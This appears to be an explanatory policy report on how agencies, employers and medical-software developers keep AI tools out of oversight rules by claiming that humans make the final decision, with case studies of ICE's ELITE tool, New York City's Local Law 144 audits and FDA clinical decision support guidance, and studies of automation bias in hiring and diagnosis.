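OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 AI uses from 41 agencies, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact. They presumed another 110 were high-impact but determined that they were not. Neither AI Analytics nor FedScoop breaks down the 110 by agency, but FedScoop gives separate counts for two departments.

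| | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, determined not to be | Determined not to be, as a share of both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All reporting agencies | 445 | 110 | 20% |
| DHS, active uses, January 2026 | 51 | 46 | 47% |
| HHS | 2 | 13 or more | At least 87% |

The HHS figure is uncertain because FedScoop's count of 13 "additional" entries may not include two tools it had already described. If the DHS and HHS counts carried over into the consolidated file, these two departments made more than half of the determinations. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact. NASA told FedScoop that it had first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then assessed them and decided that they did not meet the criteria.

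These shares cannot show which agency classifies correctly, because a department with many clerical tools near sensitive decisions would have a high share even if every determination were sound. But HHS labelled four uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and its 2025 inventory lists none of them as high-impact.

Agencies give similar reasons. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, found that many agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. DHS gave the technology's supporting role as the reason in most of its cases, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

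HHS's refugee office cares for migrant children who arrive without a parent or are separated from one. It uses software from Palantir, a data-analytics company, to process border officials' notices about separated parents. HHS called the tool "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices". It gave almost the same reason for a tool that processes reports about the safety of children the office has released. A similar tool in the 2024 inventory also recommended which reports staff should handle first, but the 2025 entry does not mention prioritisation. If HHS removed that function, it had a real reason to lower the classification. But extraction can still affect what happens to a child. The office receives hundreds of these reports a day and has too few people to review them, so staff may not notice when the software misses an important detail.

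DHS does not always give a reason for deciding that a tool is not high-impact. In its July 2026 update, Customs and Border Protection moved a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to "determined not". FedScoop reported that the agency gave no justification and erased the entries describing the tool's safeguards. Outsiders can no longer compare the new classification with the earlier risk work.

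### The ELITE tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement

The best-documented dispute is over Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which Palantir supplies to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE began using it in June 2025. Large language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers use the results to build leads.

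DHS determined that ELITE is not high-impact. It justified this by saying that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers review and validate them, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. But another field in the same entry describes the outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses", which officers share across offices to coordinate operations. An enriched lead is more than an address in a standard format, so the entry doesn't make clear what officers receive.

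Reporters have described a more powerful tool, ELITE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, based on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony, reported in January 2026 that the tool maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. According to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*, the score runs from 0 to 100, and officers use it to judge whether an address is worth a visit. They can also draw a boundary around an area and see all the potential targets inside it.

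An ICE officer identified as J.B. testified about the app in December 2025, in a case over arrests in Woodburn, Oregon. Agents had detained at least 31 people there on 30 October, and J.B.'s team had an oral target of eight arrests a day. The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy* quotes him comparing the app to Google Maps and saying it shows how many people live in an area and how likely they are to be there. He also said the app could show 100% and be wrong, and added, "You still do your checks."

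His testimony supports both sides because officers make at least two decisions in an operation, first where to go and then whom to arrest. Checks at the scene may prevent the score from settling whom they arrest, but they come too late to affect where they go. Officers may question a resident only because they used the map to choose her building. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, testimony described agents in the Oregon operation going to an apartment complex after "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. If that intelligence came from ELITE, the tool helped determine who encountered the agents. The judge also highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate". That does not show that officers ignored the leads, since a team can still go to an address because of a wrong one.

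The checks failed in at least one case. J.B.'s team recorded that the lead plaintiff had entered the country unlawfully, when she had come on a valid visa. Although one arrest is not enough to estimate an error rate, DHS's justification depends on officers validating information before they act and includes no evidence of how well they do so.

The reporting does not rule out one possible defence for DHS. Memo 25-21 applies to the functions of a system that use AI, not necessarily to the whole system. If the language models only extract addresses, and ordinary software draws the map and calculates the score, then DHS's statement could be true of the AI even if ELITE as a whole directs raids. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that ELITE's data sources, accuracy and role in arrests remain undisclosed. DHS could test the narrower claim by producing the same maps with and without the AI-extracted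 addresses. If the same areas and people stood out on both versions, the AI would contribute little to the choice of location. If they differed, DHS would need to find out whether officers' plans changed too.

DHS has classified a comparable tool differently. ICE's Hurricane Score rated, from one to five, how likely immigrants living in the community were to abscond while their cases were pending. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* quotes the department's description, under which officers "may" consider the score "along with many other factors". DHS still labelled the tool high-impact, and had retired it by July 2026. If considering other factors did not exempt the Hurricane Score, officers' further investigation is a weak reason for exempting ELITE.

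### What outside checks have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022. GAO found that five agencies provided comprehensive information and the other 15 provided incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. The audit tested the quality of the records before either memo existed, so it provides no evidence on whether later determinations were correct.

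Researchers studying the newer inventories have mostly had to rely on agencies' own descriptions. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained to FedScoop that agencies do not publish their full analyses, so outsiders cannot check them. AI Analytics found that about 71% of the safeguard fields for high-impact uses were blank. OMB requires those fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and agencies can leave them blank for tools they have determined are not high-impact, so the figure does not show that agencies skipped the work in 71% of cases.

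The Oregon case produced sworn evidence about how officers use ELITE, but a court hearing a dispute over arrests has a different task from an auditor who compares decisions. An auditor who wanted to know why officers made an arrest would normally start with the arrest reports, and those may be unreliable. OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (November 2026) reported that US District Judge Mustafa Kasubhai had found that an ICE officer lied in an Oregon arrest report, and that he questioned the truthfulness of all ICE arrest reports produced in the state.

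People affected by a determination have no clear way to contest it. Memo 25-21 governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can challenge DHS's classification of ELITE. Immigrant rights lawyers have instead sued for the release of Palantir's contracts and ICE's training material for ImmigrationOS, a related Palantir system, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. The training material could show what ICE tells officers to do with the software's output, but only operational records could show whether officers do it.

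## Hiring tools and the New York City bias audit

New York City's bias-audit law covers hiring software only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its recruiters use the software that way. A private employer that considers its software exempt does not have to publish anything, whereas a federal agency that decides a listed tool is not high-impact must at least record its decision.

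### The audit and the notice

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are computational processes, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produce a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems like these. The law took effect in July 2023, after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection twice delayed it while writing the detailed rules.

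An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must pay an independent auditor to examine it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how it scores them, and reports an *impact ratio* for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

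Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 200 men for interview (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%). The women's impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination worth investigating. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool, although discrimination laws would still apply.

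The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. City guidance summarised on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, limits this duty to candidates who live in the city. The notice must mention that candidates can ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* points out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

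Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A federal discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with low impact ratios could help the plaintiffs. An employer that claims an exemption therefore saves the auditor's fee and avoids creating evidence against itself.

### One screening tool, described in different ways

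The department's final rule, issued in April 2023, narrowed the phrase "substantially assist or replace". As the law firm Perkins Coie summarises it, the law covers a tool only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies solely on the output and considers no other factor;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

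Every row of the table below involves the same example software, which reads applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100.

| How the employer describes its use | Is the tool covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software rejects everyone who scores below 60, and nobody reads those applications | Yes | The employer relies solely on the score |
| The score counts for 40%, a recruiter's rating for 30% and experience for 30% | Yes | The score outweighs each other criterion |
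| The score counts for 30%, the rating for 35% and experience for 35% | No | Both other criteria outweigh the score |
| All three criteria count equally | No | The score does not outweigh the others |
| Recruiters draw up a shortlist, then remove anyone with a low score | Yes | The score overrules the recruiters |
| Recruiters look at the score "along with everything else" | The employer decides | Nobody has measured the weight |

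The weights in the third row would satisfy the rule, but they are a poor guide to how much the employer relies on the tool. Suppose a recruiter rates Ana 70 and Ben 68, and they score 75 and 72 for experience. Ana's average on those two criteria is 72.5 and Ben's is 70. The tool then gives Ana 40 and Ben 85. With the employer's weights, Ben's total is 74.5 and Ana's is 62.75, so Ben gets the interview.

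Ana would have got it without the tool. The tool's score had the lowest weight but still decided the result, because the tool's scores were 45 points apart and the recruiter's ratings were two points apart. An official might argue that the score overruled a conclusion in Ana's favour. The employer could reply that it never drew a conclusion before adding the score.

Many employers have no fixed weights, so only the last row of the table can apply to them. *Null Compliance* notes that, as a result, applicants may encounter the same vendor's tool at two employers but be protected by an audit at only one. The vendor cannot settle whether the law covers its tool, because the law places its duties on employers and employment agencies. SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, reports that an earlier version of the law would have covered most such tools, but that its scope changed late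 in the drafting.

The Cornell and Data & Society researchers would base the law's scope on the system's purpose instead. It would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. The European Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach by treating candidate ranking as high-risk. Under the researchers' proposal, an employer whose recruiters really ignore the scores would still have to pay for an audit. The researchers concede that the present definition may give employers a reason to limit a tool's influence, and their proposal would remove that reason.

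### What 391 employers published

To find out how employers had responded, the researchers trained 155 Cornell students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mainly of organisations that had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

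The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These figures are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The share of covered employers that posted an audit would be 100% if only the 18 used one, but 9% if 200 did. An employer with no audit on its website might have no such tool, be unaware of the law, or have decided that its tool was exempt. It might also be looking for an auditor or hiding an unfavourable result. Or it might have posted the audit where the students did not look, or emailed its notices only to applicants, in which case the students would not have seen them because they did not apply. Some of these employers would be obeying the law and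 others breaking it, but a job seeker could not tell which. The researchers call this *null compliance*.

An employer's silence also does not show that it has claimed an exemption. The emails are the best evidence of how often employers claim one. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That is a small and self-selected group, and some of them may use no hiring software at all. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law seems to have changed some behaviour.

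One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. Others announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That is not enough for an exemption, because the law also covers a tool that counts for more than any other criterion.

The published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are, because employers with poor results may be more likely to keep them private or to decide that the law does not apply. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who work in the audit industry, and some said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail that rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

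### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city has powers that the students lacked, but has made little use of them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

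The department waited for complaints, and many would not have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, operators misdirected 75% of them. Complaining is also hard because an applicant who receives no notice may not know that a tool scored her, let alone how much weight the score carried.

The department had also reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. They blamed the department for not following its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office. The 17 problems are not proven violations, and one company may account for more than one of them. Even so, the gap suggests that the department's single finding is a poor measure of how well employers were complying.

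According to DLA Piper, both reviews examined audits that companies had posted. The reviews could reveal a defective audit, but not whether an employer with no audit was right to consider itself exempt. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show that recruiters see applicants already sorted by score, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the score is a minor factor. To measure the score's influence, the department would also need decisions that recruiters made without seeing the score.

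The law was still in force in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed the enforcement gaps among developments employers should follow. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Whether people who make the final choice follow biased advice

Employers that use AI in hiring can usually say that a person makes the decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. They tested how much biased recommendations change the choices of people who are free to ignore them.

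The researchers recruited 575 US adults online, got usable data from 528, and asked them to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

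Each participant first completed a trial without AI advice. In three more trials, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés, and also tested the same degree of bias in the opposite direction. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

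Participants chose three of four matched candidates, so each group always got at least one interview and the advice could affect only which group got the third. The table gives the estimated probability that the third interview went to a white candidate, based on 1,526 trials.

| AI advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
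| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

For well-paid jobs, severely biased advice moved the third place by about 40 percentage points in either direction. Every difference between biased advice and no advice was statistically significant, except when moderately biased advice favoured non-white candidates for poorly paid jobs. When the bias was moderate, participants chose white candidates at about the same rate as the AI recommended them.

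The experiment is a removal test because it compares choices made with and without the AI's advice, but it probably overstates the effect in ordinary recruitment. The candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason not to follow the advice. A recruiter who sees that one applicant is much stronger should be harder to sway. In the Wisconsin bail trial, where judges decided real cases, recommendations raised agreement by only about six points, although the two measures are not directly comparable. In the hiring experiment, the trial without advice also always came first, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the difference.

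The participants were not professional recruiters either. Previous hiring experience did not noticeably change the results, but few online volunteers are likely to have screened applications for a living. Wilson and colleagues say earlier research is inconsistent on whether people amplify or correct an AI's bias. They cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the AI when they noticed its bias. Other studies they cite found that personality traits such as self-confidence affect how readily recruiters trust unbiased recommendations. There is therefore little evidence on how working recruiters respond to biased advice.

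After participants had made their choices, the researchers asked how important the recommendations had been. Among those who answered "not important", severe advice had shifted choices by an average of 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, and by 49 points when it ran against them. This analysis was exploratory and divided participants into small groups, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But an employer whose recruiters behaved like this could report in good faith that they gave the tool little weight, and under the New York rule that report could exempt the tool from an audit.

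### How California and Colorado drafted their rules

Later rules in other states differ in what they cover. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice about AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Broader rules in California and Colorado apply from 1 January 2027 and cover areas such as housing, lending and health care as well as employment.

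| | New York City | California | Colorado |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the technology must do to be covered | "Substantially assist or replace" discretion | Replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making | "Materially influence" a consequential decision |
| What an employer would claim to avoid the rule | Another criterion counts at least as much, and the output overrules nothing | A qualified person analyses the output and makes the decision | The output does not materially influence the decision |
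| Main duties | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice | Notice, opt-out, explanation on request | Notice, explanation of adverse decisions, correction of data, human review |
| Start | July 2023 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with a court order limiting enforcement |

California's rule forms part of the regulations under its consumer privacy act. A business can avoid it by showing that a human really makes the decision, and the regulations define what this involves. As Taft's *Reminder* (2026), another law firm's note, sets out, the reviewer must:

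- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An inspector could check much of this from training records, job descriptions and the information on a recruiter's screen. That makes it easier to enforce than the New York rule, which depends on how a recruiter mentally weighs each factor. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, add that a reviewer who never departs from the system's recommendation may look like a rubber stamp. A high agreement rate alone is weak evidence of this, but it would be hard to explain why a reviewer had never disagreed in thousands of cases.

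A business can meet California's definition even when the software changes its decisions. The test is better at detecting a reviewer who has no real role than one whom the software influences. Participants in the Washington experiment saw the recommendations and the résumés, and could choose whomever they liked. They arguably met all three conditions, if four minutes is long enough to analyse five résumés, and the definition does not mention time. Yet biased advice changed many of their choices.

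Employers that do fall under the California rule have a separate exception for some hiring decisions. According to the lawyers on Mondaq, it removes only the duty to let applicants opt out, so employers must still provide notices and explanations and conduct risk assessments. An employer loses the exception if the tool does not work for its intended purpose, assesses something unrelated to the job or discriminates on a protected characteristic. The employer would presumably have to test the tool to know whether the exception still applied.

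Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced the state's earlier AI Act. Its wording closely resembles the EU's "materially influencing" and concerns the effect of the output rather than the reviewer's role, so even genuine, independent human review does not necessarily exempt a tool. According to the Mondaq article, the same is true of Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which also brings new requirements in 2027. The score that lost Ana her interview would probably be covered in Colorado because it changed the result. It would not be covered in New York, and in California coverage would depend on who made the final choice and how.

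The broader definition brings different duties, which do not include a yearly bias audit, according to the summary in The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). An employer must notify applicants and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part the technology played. Applicants can ask to see and correct certain personal data and can request a meaningful human review where commercially reasonable. Developers must give employers documentation on intended uses, known limitations and appropriate human review, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. These duties would help a rejected applicant question her own result, but they would be less useful than New York's impact ratios for finding a pattern across thousands of applicants.

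A federal lawsuit has delayed Colorado's enforcement. In April 2026, the US Department of Justice, which the president had ordered to set up an AI litigation task force, intervened in a case against the state's original AI Act. On 27 April, the court approved an agreement that also covers the replacement law. Once Colorado adopts its final regulations, the plaintiff has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction. The state's attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

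The order does not strike down the law, and employers' duties under the law still begin on 1 January. The state was still writing the regulations on 10 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's account of that date. If it had adopted them on 15 December, the plaintiff would have had until 12 January to file, so the period without enforcement would probably have run past 1 January. Taft's note of 2 December gave the same start date for California's rule.

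## Medical software that doctors are not meant to rely on

US law exempts some medical software from regulation if its developer intends doctors to check its recommendations instead of depending on them. The developer only has to give doctors enough information to check them, and nobody has to show that doctors do. By contrast, California's rule for hiring tools requires a business to show that a person analyses the output.

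The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. A developer of such software may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it, must follow quality-control rules, and must report deaths and serious injuries that the product may have caused. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a device, which released its developers from these duties.

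### The four criteria

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, gives the agency's reading of it. A software function is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
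2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the intent is not for her to "rely primarily" on it when deciding about an individual patient.

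The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reads the guidance as confirming that the FDA still oversees any software that analyses medical images to produce diagnostic recommendations. The third criterion covers doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed staff, but not patients.

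The fourth criterion contains the non-reliance claim. Like the EU's "intended purpose", it concerns what the developer intends the software to do. The word "primarily" allows a doctor to give the recommendation some weight, which makes the claim hard to refute with an ordinary removal test. Suppose a doctor changes her treatment for 30 patients in 100 after seeing the software's recommendations. She may have read the evidence each time and found it convincing, or she may have accepted the recommendations without reading anything. The removal test gives 30 changed decisions in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester would have to give her some wrong recommendations and see whether she rejects them.

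Developers judge for themselves whether their software meets the criteria, and they do not have to register an exempt product or notify the FDA. The agency can still object if it thinks a product is a device. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring a software function back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after giving notice and inviting comments. The exemption does not cover software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of devices.

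### What the doctor needs in order to check

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling should give the doctor:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
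- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is proprietary. They do not bind developers, who may find another way to make independent review possible. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not ask for evidence that doctors read the information or reject the software's bad recommendations.

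Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, however much its developer discloses, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the information. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. The FDA bases this rule on *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the system did not prompt her.

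The FDA published its first final interpretation of the criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in September 2022. It issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction about urgent decisions.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
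| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, and the worked examples still cite criterion 3 as well |
| Explanation of the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |
| Causes of automation bias | Single outputs and time pressure | Time pressure |

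Lawyers describe the change on single recommendations differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note, treats software that gives a single recommendation as potentially outside the device definition. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that such software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The text of the guidance supports their reading. The difference matters to developers because withdrawing enforcement discretion is easier than changing the statute.

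The new policy also depends on a judgement that the doctor may not be able to check. One of the FDA's examples is software that usually lists several possible diagnoses but may show only one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the software wrongly dismisses an alternative, the doctor does not see it. In 2022 the FDA warned that a person who sees a single output is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The 2026 guidance omits this warning without giving a reason.

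Whether the FDA regulates a risk score now depends largely on how far ahead the score predicts. The agency does not intend to regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Under the guidance, the FDA also does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance does not give a cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days.

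### A kidney-disease tool and a mammogram tool

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software helps doctors treat end-stage kidney disease. It uses the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record to list treatment options from clinical guidelines. It meets the first two criteria for exemption because the laboratory results are finished values that count as medical information, and the third because it gives a professional a list of options.

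The software meets the fourth criterion because the labelling identifies the inputs and the guidelines, and the output shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' conditions for each treatment. The output also shows whether any expected information was missing. The decision is not urgent, and the developer expects doctors to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines.

Another example is software that suggests what to do after a routine mammogram. It analyses the patient's record, including the findings in the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. This tool also meets the first three criteria, and doctors have time to consider its suggestions, but the FDA treats it as a device for three reasons:

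- The developer does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record or the report.
- Doctors cannot see whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- The output does not identify the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

The developer could probably correct all three by improving the labelling and the display, without changing the algorithm. The FDA would then no longer regulate the software, even though it would make the same mistakes as before, but doctors would have information that might help them notice some of those mistakes.

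How much it would help depends on what a doctor can do with it. For the kidney tool, she can check the guideline's conditions herself. She cannot do this with a pattern learned from 100,000 mammogram cases. At best she can judge whether the validation results are good enough and whether her patient resembles the people in the data, which may not reveal that a particular recommendation is wrong.

### Who welcomed the revision and who opposed it

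The 2022 guidance was unpopular with software developers. According to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026), an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw it, arguing that it differed materially from the draft the public had commented on. The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025 and defended its interpretation, then relaxed some of the same positions a year later. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's note, lists the current chairman of the Senate health committee among the critics of the 2022 version.

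Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington considers it less radical than that description suggests, since most of the FDA's existing policies remain. The firm also complains that the guidance does not explain how AI products could meet the criteria, although the FDA had announced it as a policy on AI. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that a developer might summarise for doctors.

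Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure recommendations, which they think will help companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They also ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score or a likely diagnosis can harm patients if nobody has properly validated it. They call it unusual that the FDA issued a revision of this size without first inviting public comment.

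In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026), of the University of Maryland School of Medicine, warn that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. They also argue that making an output explainable is not enough. Researchers still need to find out how much information to give doctors, when to give it and how to present it, because too little could hide a problem and too much could obscure the important details.

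The law firm Cooley criticises the FDA from the opposite direction. It argues that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency still supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That is weak support for a rule about doctors, but researchers have since tested automation bias on doctors directly.

### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

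A randomised study in the medical journal JAMA came close to testing the idea behind the fourth criterion. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 clinicians from 13 US states, including hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They asked the clinicians how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

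The clinicians first assessed cases without AI, and their diagnoses were correct 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard AI model in some cases and from a systematically biased model in others. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, an overlay on the chest X-ray that marked the areas the model had used.

| AI predictions shown | Change in accuracy without an explanation | Change in accuracy with an explanation |
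| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from the biased model. They reduced the harm by about 2 points, with a confidence interval from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 7 points. Ordinary predictions did help, so the study is not an argument against using AI in diagnosis. It does suggest that doctors can have a basis for reviewing advice and still follow it when it is bad.

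The FDA recommends explaining which data the developer used and how well the model performed in trials, but the explanations in this study were overlays on X-rays, which show neither. A model that analyses X-rays would also be a device under the first criterion. A better test would give doctors wrong recommendations from software that met all four criteria, with the full labelling available to half of them.

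Experience seems to give doctors some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions, and had made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists never worked without suggestions, so the gaps combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. But the most experienced radiologists could examine every image themselves, and they still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

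Training in using AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received the advice unaltered, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given the errors scored 73% on diagnosis and the other group scored 85%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The sample was small, but the estimated plausible range for the difference, 7 to 21 points, excludes zero.

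Doctors in all three studies worked on test cases, so they had less reason to be careful than they would with a patient. The researchers also planted errors far more often than a good product would make them. The measured losses are therefore probably a poor guide to the harm in a real clinic, though rare errors might be harder to catch because doctors would have more reason to trust the tool.

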